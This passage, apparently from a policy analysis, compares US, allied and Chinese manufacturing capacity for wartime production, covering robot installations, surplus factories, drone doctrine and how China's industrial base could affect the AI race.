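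Allied capacity closes less of the gap in robots. IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) counts 44,500 robots installed in Japan and 30,600 in South Korea in 2024. The United States installed about 34,000, bringing the three countries' total to 109,000, compared with 295,000 in China. The United States also might not be able to rely on allied factories in a war with China, because many are within range of Chinese missiles and allied governments might stay out.

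Much of China's manufacturing capacity would be of little use for weapons. China makes over half of the world's textiles but only about a quarter of its vehicles, according to Baldwin. CSIS says it still trails in chips and aircraft. Its chip factories depend on imported equipment, and the C919, its first home-grown large airliner, relies heavily on foreign parts. American and allied plants might therefore be better suited to making a new missile that needed advanced chips. *Made in China 2025*, from the USCC, which advises Congress on China, found that the country met its industrial goals in only about half of the sectors it focused on, but also called China a formidable competitor in many leading technologies.

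Some of China's surplus factory capacity might be useful in a war. CSIS notes that heavy subsidies have drawn too many firms into the same industries, and that many now sell at prices their competitors can't match. This surplus is a burden in peacetime, but a government that needed drones could order idle battery and motor plants to run at full capacity. In the Second World War, by contrast, the US War Production Board had to take such capacity away from car buyers.

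A military backed by more factories won't necessarily make good use of them. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Washington research group ISW, suggests that China's military may be preparing for technologically advanced drone warfare that is poorly suited to the fighting in Ukraine, which uses up large numbers of cheap drones. ISW adds that the Chinese approach may prove better over time. But if China chose small numbers of sophisticated drones, it would give up part of its industrial advantage.

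China's industrial lead could also shrink the US lead in AI. Davidson notes that China might come to lead in AI if superintelligence requires a huge industrial build-out, since data centres need power stations, transformers and cooling equipment. China also has about 2 million robots working in its factories, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), and its latest five-year plan directs AI research towards physical uses. Those robots could supply the data on physical work that robot developers lack. Chips are the main obstacle, because China would still need them however quickly it built data centres. If it solved that problem while keeping its factories, the United States would face a rival with equally good designs and up to three times the output, which under the square law is up to nine times the strength.
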